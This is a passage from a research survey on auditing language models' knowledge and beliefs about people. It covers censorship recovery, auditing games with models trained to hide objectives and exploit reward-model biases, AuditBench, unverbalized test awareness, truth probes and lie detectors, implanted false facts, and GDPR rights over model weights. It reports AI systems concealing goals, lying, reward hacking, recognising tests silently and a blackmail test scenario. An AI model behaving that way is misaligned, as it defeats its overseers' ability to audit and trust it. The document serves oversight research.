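The censored Qwen3 models offer a more natural test because their developers trained them to withhold information before researchers studied them. Casademunt and colleagues asked them about real events and groups. One question was which symbols people in China use to remember the Tiananmen protests, and the reference list of answers includes candles, the Goddess of Democracy and the image of Tank Man.

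Changing the form of the prompt recovered many of the withheld facts. One method showed the models 16 earlier exchanges with truthful answers to unrelated questions, and another had them continue a text outside the usual chat format. Both also worked on the much more capable DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Even random earlier exchanges helped, so the examples may have worked mainly by taking the models out of the setting in which they had learned to censor.

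For the smaller Qwen3 model, retraining on honest answers recovered far more facts than any prompt did. Retraining changes the model's weights but doesn't require interpreting its activations. The researchers also searched sparse autoencoder features for withheld facts but found no evidence that this worked. Most features reflected only the tokens that activated them.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could tell which of the models' answers were false. The simplest method was to show a model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether the answer was accurate. This worked nearly as well as having an uncensored model judge the answers. However, the results depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked the smaller model whether its last response contained anything inaccurate or biased, it reported a problem more often after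 truthful answers than after false ones.

They compared this with a linear probe trained on 306 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the assistant makes the same statement, but the user asks for accurate information in one conversation and false information in the other. On censored subjects, the probe was less accurate than asking the larger model and about as accurate as asking the smaller one. It also took less compute, because the model didn't have to write a judgement. An auditor who learns from either method that an answer is false still has to find the true one.

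### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden property, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one with a model that pursued a concealed objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators found the objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with AI investigators and a version of the model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had trained on documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an investigator had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited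 errors in reward models.

Earlier interpretability tools had helped mainly by leading investigators to the training documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators without access to any training data won 12% to 15% of games with these autoencoders and less than 3% without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is one of the clearest cases in which reading activations found something that questioning missed, though the investigators still lost most games.

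The autoencoder's verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it may have drawn on its own memory of the documents. This matters less when the target withholds that information, because the investigators couldn't easily get it by questioning the target.

The results also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed particular biases but not reward models in general. The researchers had chosen the successful layer using earlier work on the same model, which an auditor with an unfamiliar model couldn't do. The autoencoders also didn't help investigators find significantly more of the model's habits. When investigators could search only the data from the model's first stage of training, they often found the invented paper almost immediately with an ordinary text search, so the autoencoders added nothing.

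### AuditBench

Conversation alone can also reveal implanted behaviours. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven out of ten.

AuditBench compares such black-box methods with white-box tools on the same models. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. They taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods. Two of the behaviours involve named entities: a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

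An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The most successful tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

The white-box tools helped most with models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The strongest black-box tools did better even on the models where the white-box tools helped most.

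One document-trained model was sceptical of specific AI regulations. Conversation alone revealed this behaviour in one of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised the count to eight and Activation Oracles to 14, but two black-box tools reached 15. No white-box tool helped to reveal the favouritism towards Anthropic. A black-box tool that had the model write users' messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

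Some of the white-box failures occurred because the agent didn't follow up on useful evidence. For a model that cheated on coding problems, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. These pointed towards the hidden behaviour, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles instead. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same output, so AuditBench may understate how much information the internals contain.

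### A model's picture of its user

A chatbot's user is also an entity, and the model may associate them with attributes it never mentions. It infers most of these from the conversation instead of recalling them from training. If the model treats a user as wealthy or poorly educated, that may affect its advice.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes an interface that uses probes to display the chatbot's internal model of its user, including age, gender and education. One version also lets users change that model. In the user study, the probes' accuracy rose steadily for men as the conversation went on but improved much less for women, whose gender and education the probes often got wrong.

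A mismatch between the probe's reading and the user's real attributes doesn't show whether the probe misread the model or the model was wrong about the user.

A probe may also detect only the user's words. Viegas (2024) reports 97% accuracy for a probe that separates upper from lower socio-economic status, but asks whether such probes read the model's picture of the user or simple word associations. After "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy. An auditor could test this with "My neighbour owns a Rolls-Royce car!". If the reading stayed the same, the probe would probably be responding to the car rather than to who owns it.

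Changing a model's activations can also help check whether a decoder reads information the model uses. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about its user from its activations. The decoders did better than asking the model directly and transferred to new contexts. They also predicted how the model would behave after the researchers edited its internals, which suggests that the model uses the information they extract.

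*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a related tool that reduces the activations to a small set of active concepts, then answers questions from those concepts. The tool also outperformed direct prompting and revealed that models had used hints they did not report.

The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered some English prompts in Russian shows how such a picture can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations, each with Claude switching to a different language, and found that the autoencoder's descriptions hardly mentioned any foreign language except the one Claude would switch to. The word "vodka" in one prompt doesn't appear to explain the mentions of Russian, because they began before that word and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

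### Whether a model recognises a test

Safety tests are only informative if a model behaves in them as it would in normal use, so developers want to know whether it recognises them. Counting how often it mentions a test isn't enough, because it can recognise one without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results on two Claude models. When asked about the interaction afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time. Yet spontaneous mentions of a test fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6.

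Asking a model afterwards whether it recognized a test also has drawbacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question can lead the model to notice clues it had missed, and that its answer may not be honest. They instead used a natural language autoencoder to describe Claude Opus 4.6's activations at 50 random points in each response. They counted a conversation as showing awareness if another model judged that at least one of the descriptions showed recognition of a test.

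By this measure, Claude showed awareness of being tested in 16% of conversations in a test of destructive actions while coding, although it never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports 26% for a popular set of programming problems and less than 1% for real user conversations. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, one description included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", but Claude expressed no such suspicion in its written reasoning.

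No one can directly observe whether Claude recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when recognition should change. The measure was generally higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they added a direction associated with testing to Claude's activations, and fell when they subtracted that direction. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic, although several of these differences were too small to be reliable.

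These checks support using the measure to compare tests. They don't show how often Claude recognises a test, because the rule of one description in 50 is arbitrary. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which Claude openly mentioned being in a test, because the 50 points rarely fell on the relevant words.

To test other white-box methods, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark its response with a section sign (§) whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention being tested in its reasoning. The sign appeared in less than 1% of responses when the prompt stated that the conversation was not a test, so it seems to depend on whether the model believes it is being tested. It mostly tracked obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

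The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it. They built their tools on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant. The methods worked best just before the model began reasoning. At that point, the best probe had a median AUC of 0.66 across four datasets. The Jacobian Lens, which uses averaged Jacobians to project activations onto the vocabulary, reached 0.72. Activation Oracles reached 0.63, compared with 0.58 for the same model without oracle training. All three were close to chance on one dataset. These are the best results from many settings, so an auditor who had to choose a setting in advance would probably do worse.

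The two sets of results are compatible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared rates between groups of conversations. Donnelly and colleagues tried to classify each conversation, which is harder, and didn't test natural language autoencoders. For now, an auditor has better grounds for comparing how recognisable two tests are than for saying that a model recognised a test in a particular conversation.

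### From planted secrets to ordinary attributes

Results on planted secrets depend heavily on how the model is trained. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without any unrelated conversations, which biased the activations towards the secret and made the white-box tools look unrealistically effective. The results above come from models trained with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret material. AuditBench shows a similar effect, since behaviours taught through documents were easier to find than those taught through examples.

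Even with this correction, the secret-word model differs from a model that learned about Maria Silva in ordinary training. The secret-word model has to use its word every time it gives a hint, whereas the other model may go through millions of conversations in which her favourite board game is irrelevant. Cywiński and colleagues also suggest that secrets that arise naturally may be more spread out inside the model and therefore harder to read.

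Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to extract by prompting, since a short round of training probably conceals information less thoroughly than a developer's full training would. Both kinds of method may therefore succeed less often on ordinary models. The finding that prompting usually does at least as well as reading internals is more likely to hold for ordinary models, because changing the prompt also worked on the censored models, while sparse autoencoders didn't. But Casademunt and colleagues didn't try verbalizers, and they asked about widely documented subjects, not private people.

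Most of what a model leaves out about a private person is information that nobody trained it to conceal. It may omit Maria Silva's love of Scrabble, for example, because the association is too weak to appear in an answer, and a method that gets past a refusal won't strengthen it. To separate the two cases, researchers could mix biographies of invented people into a large body of ordinary training text and then train the model to refuse questions about half of these people. Comparing the two halves would show how well each method recovers withheld attributes and weakly associated ones.

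## When a decoded attribute counts as a belief

A probe that reads "Brazil" from the activation at "Silva" can show that the target model links Maria Silva to Brazil. Saying that the model believes she is Brazilian is a stronger claim. People who oversee AI systems need that stronger claim to call a false answer about her country a lie, because a model lies only if it believes something other than what it outputs.

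Containing information isn't enough for belief. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan compares a language model to an encyclopedia, which contains the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda but doesn't literally know it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that even an internal state that represents the world doesn't have to be a belief. Someone who imagines that Maria Silva is Brazilian represents her as Brazilian without believing it. But *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) points out that strict definitions of belief exclude many beliefs that real people hold, so the standard shouldn't be too high.

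Shanahan also argues that a bare language model can't have beliefs, because it only predicts which words follow others. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans track the truth about many things. A model might likewise track what is true because doing so helps it predict text, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

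### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The criteria apply to an internal representation of truth, which is something in the activations that marks a statement as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. The auditor therefore runs the model on the whole statement "Maria Silva is Brazilian" and uses a probe trained on true and false statements to test whether the model marks it as true.

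Accuracy means that the probe is mostly right about things the model should know, such as that Pelé was Brazilian. The probe can meet this standard even if Maria Silva isn't Brazilian. Once it works on settled facts, the auditor can also use it to look for false beliefs. If researchers invented her, the auditor can check the model's beliefs about her only against the text they wrote. For such cases, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest asking whether the model's beliefs are reasonable given its training data.

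To be coherent, the probe should give the same result for "Maria Silva is Brazilian" and "Maria Silva comes from Brazil", and the opposite result for "Maria Silva is not Brazilian". Its results for combinations, such as "Maria Silva is Brazilian and Paris is in France", should also be consistent with its results for their parts. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests coherence by putting a premise before the statement, once affirmed and once denied. The probe's score for "Maria Silva is Brazilian" should rise after "Maria Silva has a Brazilian passport" and fall after "Maria Silva does not have a Brazilian passport".

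Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. A probe that classifies statements about a person's country should also work on statements about that person's favourite food and the locations of cities, so a probe trained only to detect Brazil fails. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because without it nobody could trust the probe on a statement whose truth is unknown.

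The last criterion, use, is that the representation guides what the model does. If the model believes that Maria Silva is Brazilian, that should affect which passport it mentions when it plans her holiday and which language it suggests for a letter to her grandmother.

No single criterion is sufficient. A probe could be accurate by detecting whether a statement is commonly believed, since nearly every statement that researchers can confidently label as true is also commonly believed. Coherence doesn't rule this out, because such a probe can also pass many consistency tests.

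### Truth probes and negation

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements. The probes could distinguish true statements from false ones about subjects absent from their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B. Their last-layer probes, trained on six subjects, correctly classified 82.6% of statements about a seventh, scientific facts.

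The researchers then tested negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to 40.8%, which is worse than guessing. Retraining the probes on the original scientific facts plus negated statements about companies raised accuracy only to 52.6%. An auditor using such a probe might find that it labels both "Maria Silva is Brazilian" and "Maria Silva is not Brazilian" as true, which would reveal nothing about what the model believes.

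Levinstein and Herrmann also tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that Collin Burns and colleagues designed to find truth without labels. It takes a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, and trains a probe *p* to minimise

$$\left[1-p(x^+)-p(x^-)\right]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. The probes met both conditions but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, because they had learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although only about half of each were true.

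In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation for the failure on negation in *Truth is Universal*. They found one direction in activation space that tracks truth in general and another whose relation to truth reverses when a statement is negated. Let *τ* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *π* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, a probe that gives weight *a* to the general direction and *b* to the other produces the score

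$$s=a\tau+b\tau\pi=\tau(a+b\pi)$$

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 1.5, a true affirmative statement scores 2.5, but a true negated statement scores −0.5 and looks false. The problem can't show up when training only on affirmative statements, because the two directions match on all of them. With negated statements in the training data, the probe can learn to ignore the second direction. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier this way, and it labeled 94% of simple statements correctly.

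Whether a truth probe works on negated statements also depends on the target model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B but succeeded on all six in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B, though success only required an AUC above 0.5, which is a low bar. Probes on a Llama 3.1 8B with random weights scored 0.50 to 0.58 on affirmative statements, while probes on the trained model scored 1.0, so the probes weren't creating the distinction between true and false themselves.

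Truth probes can still fail on a larger model. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. But they did barely better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, when the model changed its original answer, right or wrong, to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They also failed when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the instruction.

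A probe trained on this dishonest role scored only 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. Reversing the probe's verdicts would raise the score to 0.72, so the low score doesn't show that the activations lack information about truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also warns against reading below-chance scores that way, and recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their data, it worked in every setting. They conclude that models have several truth directions, some general and some specific to a subject.

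An auditor can't be sure that the training data covers the situation in which a model will mislead. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to output the opposite of what they believed, and used the models' written reasoning to verify those beliefs. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the reasoning did best, at 82%, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that appear in reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

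### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Researchers can also give a model a false fact and test whether the model treats it as knowledge. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*, implanting 24 false facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, then compared three ways of implanting it. The first stated the fact in a persuasive prompt. The second used AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights, as ROME does. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

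Slocum and colleagues measured depth of belief by how far an implanted fact spread to related tasks, how well it held up when challenged, and how closely its internal representation resembled that of a true statement. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test whether it spread, they asked the model for smart oven code, advice on safety in commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training influenced such answers, but AlphaEdit mostly didn't.

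Only facts implanted through document training held up when challenged. When the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, most of these facts barely weakened. In a four-turn debate, the trained models often argued back when another model pointed out contradictions. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference either.

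On the internal measure, a truth probe trained on general knowledge classified most of the implanted facts as true and the originals as false, even when the fact came only from a prompt. In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that needed no implanting. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The table shows the results of document training for the four kinds of false fact.

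| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Harder probe test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | Undetected in every case |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | Undetected in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected |
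| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected |

The result for the most recent events is weaker than it looks, because the untrained model already treated many of these false versions as plausible. A probe's success doesn't prove disbelief either, because the probe may be detecting the style of the training documents. Slocum and colleagues found that theirs used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. The gravity case is better evidence of shallow belief. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

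A false claim about a private person most resembles the first kind of fact, because the model has learned nothing that contradicts it. These results suggest that a model trained on enough documents accusing Holmen of murder could come to treat the accusation as it treats true facts. But 40,000 documents on one claim is far more than the web contains about most people. Karvonen and colleagues trained facts into their models with 500 texts per person, and those facts were much more brittle, since the models often failed when asked a yes-or-no question instead.

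Models seem to believe facts in the prompt less firmly than facts they were trained on directly, even after training meant to strengthen belief in prompted facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents that assume the facts listed in its prompt are true. The model held to those facts better than an ordinary prompted model, but gave them up under repeated objections more readily than models trained directly on the fact. An auditor who wants to know what the weights contribute should therefore keep "Brazilian" out of the text in which Maria Silva's name appears.

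Challenging the model's answer is an ambiguous test, though. Suppose the model first answers that she is Brazilian and then, after four turns of argument, agrees that she is Portuguese. The belief was shallow by Slocum and colleagues' measure. Ying and colleagues treat a similar change as a lie, in which the model keeps its belief but tells an apparent expert what they want to hear. The auditor could distinguish a shallow belief from a lie by checking whether the model returns to "Brazilian" in a task the challenger isn't judging, such as filling in her visa form.

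### Attributes that the model doesn't use

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference between decoding and use with an uncle whose advice on shares is always wrong. His nephew can make accurate forecasts by reversing the advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or buy shares based on them. A probe is trained only for accurate output, so it too can be accurate without matching what the model believes or uses.

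The activation at "Silva" in "Maria Silva" may contain "Brazil" because early layers register that the surname is common there. A probe will find this information even if later layers never use it. To test whether the model uses it, the auditor shifts the activation from the Brazil side of the probe's direction to the Portugal side. The auditor then asks which passport Maria carries, which dialling code her parents have, and which team she supports at the World Cup, without mentioning her nationality. If the model uses this representation as a belief, the answers should change together. Its answer about her favourite board game should stay the same, and a shift of equal size in a random direction should not produce this pattern.

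The Miles Davis edit by Hernandez and colleagues passes the simplest version of this test, but they tested it with a prompt about the edited attribute itself. A belief that Davis played the guitar should also affect what GPT-J writes about his fingers, his amplifier and the musicians he learned from.

Ying and colleagues ran a test of use with truth directions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,024 factual questions, each with the correct answer *a*⁺ and a wrong answer of the same type *a*⁻, such as another person's name. They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct one:

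$$d=\log P(a^+)-\log P(a^-)$$

They then added a truth direction to the model's computation at layer 15 and measured the change in *d*. Directions specific to one subject raised *d* by 0.05 on average. The general direction, which separated true from false in every subject, lowered it by 0.07. If the correct answer had been ten times as probable as the wrong one, adding a specific direction would make it about 10.5 times as probable, and adding the general direction would make it about 9.3 times as probable.

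The general direction is therefore an example of something researchers can decode but the model doesn't use in the expected way. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may be a combination of specific directions, and that only the specific ones affect the output. The general direction also partly reflects agreement with users, which has little to do with these questions. All the effects were small and rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. The specific directions mostly strengthened answers the model was already most likely to give.

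*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that directions that detect deception don't necessarily control it. It cites a similar result about knowledge, where the direction for recognising a subject was unrelated to the direction for refusing questions about it. An auditor could therefore change one without affecting the other.

A change in the answers can also be hard to interpret because, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, a model's behaviour depends on more than its beliefs. An honest model that believes Maria Silva is Brazilian will answer "Brazil", while a model trained to mislead people about her will use the same belief to avoid that answer. Shifting the activation to Portugal could then make the misleading model more likely to answer "Brazil". The auditor needs some idea of how the model uses the belief to predict how the answers will change.

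### Whose belief the auditor has decoded

A model can represent what someone else believes. In a story from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), a potter named Fatima leaves her kiln off overnight, and a power surge turns it on without her noticing. The model wrongly answered that Fatima believes the kiln is hot. After the researchers changed its activations, it answered that she believes the kiln is off and cool. If the auditor's input text is a story where a neighbour thinks Maria Silva is Portuguese, a decoder could return the neighbour's belief rather than the model's own.

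The assistant's own role in a conversation can have a larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for factual answers on Gemma 3 27B. They included examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, so the probe wouldn't just learn which answer the user expected. Then they replayed a conversation in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

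By the end, the probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. Gemma's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on these questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general science. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's ratings switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. A science fiction story changed the ratings much less.

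Lampinen and colleagues think this fits role-playing better than a change in the model's beliefs. Gemma hadn't written the chakra conversation, and the effect was similar when it wrote its own side of a conversation about consciousness. But they read the activations after each answer had appeared, so they couldn't test whether the representation had produced the answer.

An auditor can check for role effects by decoding Maria Silva's country first in a neutral text and then after a conversation in which the assistant has played someone who insists she is Portuguese. If the result changes, the auditor should attribute the change to the role.

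The model may also have learned only that other people made a claim. Holmen's complaint received news coverage, and a model trained on that coverage could link his name to murder because it learned that ChatGPT had falsely accused him. A decoder that returns only "murder" can't distinguish this from a belief that he is guilty. A truth probe might, if it labels "Holmen murdered two of his children" false and "ChatGPT falsely accused Holmen of murder" true. Researchers could test whether probes make this distinction by training a model on texts about an invented woman whose neighbours all call her Portuguese, but whose birth certificate and passport show that she is Brazilian.

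### Whether there is a single list to find

On a deflationary view, a model has only dispositions to produce certain text in certain contexts, so searching for its own belief is a mistake. It is disposed to call Maria Silva Brazilian in one context and Portuguese in another, and neither is what it really believes. Levinstein and Herrmann think models may well have beliefs, but they accept the part of this argument that says no prompt can reveal what a model thinks independently of prompts, because a model can base its response on anything in the prompt. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), which infers beliefs from behaviour alone, also warns that consistent answers on one set of questions may not carry over to other contexts.

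If this view is right, an audit can only list the attributes the model associates with Maria Silva in a particular context, and there are far too many contexts to test them all.

An auditor can reply that dispositions have causes, and that the model's weights are the same in every conversation. If those weights produce the same link between Maria Silva and Brazil in many different contexts, the link is worth reporting whether or not it counts as a belief. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the model's behaviour such stable causes explain.

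Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured something close to this from outputs alone. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. For every case they asked 16 questions, including direct requests for a probability, bets and yes/no decisions. They then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes/no decision *j*:

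$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Here *α*ⱼ and *β*ⱼ are the same for every case, and *β*ⱼ is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. For the most capable models, a *z* estimated from some answers predicted the others, ranking cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. It wouldn't have done so if the answers were unrelated dispositions. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, asking for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, which is another reason to favour prompting.

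Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Some of a model's beliefs are therefore specific to one conversation. However, these cases call for judgement under uncertainty, and a fact the model has learned about Maria Silva may vary less.

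The study only partly supports the reply, because a number can predict behaviour without corresponding to any one thing inside the model. Lampinen and colleagues also found that changing the same direction could have opposite effects on Gemma's answers at different points in a conversation, which limits the reply further because a stable cause would have a consistent effect.

An auditor can test each attribute separately by decoding it and changing it in several unrelated contexts. If "Brazil" appears in all of them and shifting it to "Portugal" consistently changes which passport the model says Maria Silva holds, the attribute is a stable cause of the model's answers, and the auditor can list it without qualification. If "Scrabble" appears only after a conversation about board games, the auditor should name that context in the entry.

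## Use in privacy requests, erasure checks and outside audits

A researcher may be satisfied with an audit entry stating that a model links Maria Silva to Scrabble after a conversation about board games. The entry has to meet other standards, some of them set by law, if Silva wants the developer to correct or delete the link, or if a regulator wants to know whether a deletion worked.

### What the GDPR lets a person ask for

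Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask a company whether it processes their personal data, get a copy, and learn where the data came from. Article 16 lets them demand that the company correct inaccurate data. Article 17 lets them demand that it delete data in certain cases, such as when it processed the data unlawfully or no longer needs it. These rights apply to a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. European authorities disagree about whether weights contain such data.

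In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued that a language model's weights contain no personal data. Its example is a woman called Mia Müller, whose name a model splits into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments contains information about her, and the authority regards the learned relationships between them as general patterns of language. It contrasts both with exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they point to a particular person or object. The authority also doubts that extracting training data from a model proves that the model stores it in the legal sense, since extraction takes expertise and money and may be illegal. On this view, a person whom a chatbot describes falsely can demand access, correction and deletion for the chatbot's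 inputs and outputs, but not for the model.

Research on how models recall facts contradicts part of this argument. For many names, a model combines the fragments of the name into one vector and adds attributes to it. Kim and colleagues also recovered exact phone numbers, which are hardly general patterns of language. But these results don't show that a model has learned anything about most private people.

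The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) took a different position from Hamburg in its Opinion 28/2024. It considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it, so authorities should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant chance, for every person in its training data, that someone could extract their data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, given all the means reasonably likely to be used.

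The first test covers white-box methods because the EDPB defines extraction to include deducing personal data from the model itself with little or no use of prompts. It also lists technological developments among the factors to consider, so a model that passes today could fail once someone builds a better tool for reading activations. The EDPB treats a publicly downloadable model differently from one that only a company's employees can use, because more people will try more methods on the public model.

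Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that a model is itself personal data if someone can extract a person's data from it by reasonable means. They reply to the Hamburg authority that encoding is irrelevant, since a JPEG file of a face is personal data even though nobody can read the file directly. Models also differ from statistical reports, to which Denmark's authority had compared them, because a user can't type a name into a statistical report and get an answer about that person.

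They also argue that models must store personal data because researchers can edit it. But successful editing is much weaker evidence of storage than successful extraction, because the patching studies showed that an edit can succeed in a layer that had no role in recalling the fact.

The Court of Justice had not ruled on the question when the Hamburg authority published its paper in July 2024. Germany's federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. That is closer to the EDPB's view, although the Hamburg authority also accepts that this happens and disputes only what it implies.

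### False statements about named people

A person complaining about a false statement may not need to establish what the weights contain. noyb's complaint on behalf of Holmen relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle and concerns what ChatGPT told him. Jansen raises the prior question of whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all, and thinks the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen used his full name and real details of his life, so it appears factual. The EDPB also recognises that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate.

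Staufer and Morehouse recommend that regulators treat any consistent output about a person as personal data, whether true or false, and exclude guesses that change from one query to the next. They would give people a limited right to correct or delete attributes the model has inferred about them, but no right to access those attributes. This seems backwards, since people can't ask for corrections to attributes they have no way to see.

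A data protection lawyer whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted said that, to be useful for a deletion request, an audit should record the date, the exact model version, the prompts, the number of queries and a measure of how stable the answer is. The lawyer also said the person making the request should repeat the prompts in the ordinary chat product, because audit tools that query the model directly bypass some of its safety filters. None of this requires access to activations. For correction and deletion requests, a reproducible output is easier to obtain than internal evidence and easier for a regulator to understand.

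Access requests are harder because they require a complete list. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a company could run structured prompts under different conditions, or invite the person to propose their own. The company should then explain that the model may invent things and that complete extraction isn't technically feasible. Internal methods don't currently produce a complete list either. The oracles that Karvonen and colleagues tested on open models would give Maria Silva, on average, less than one correct attribute and more than five false ones. A company that sent her this list as a copy of her data would probably create new inaccurate data about her.

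Shared names add another risk. If the list describes a different Maria Silva, the company has disclosed someone else's data, and under Article 15 the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others. Before a company adds a decoded attribute to its reply, it should therefore have evidence that the model links that attribute to the person who made the request.

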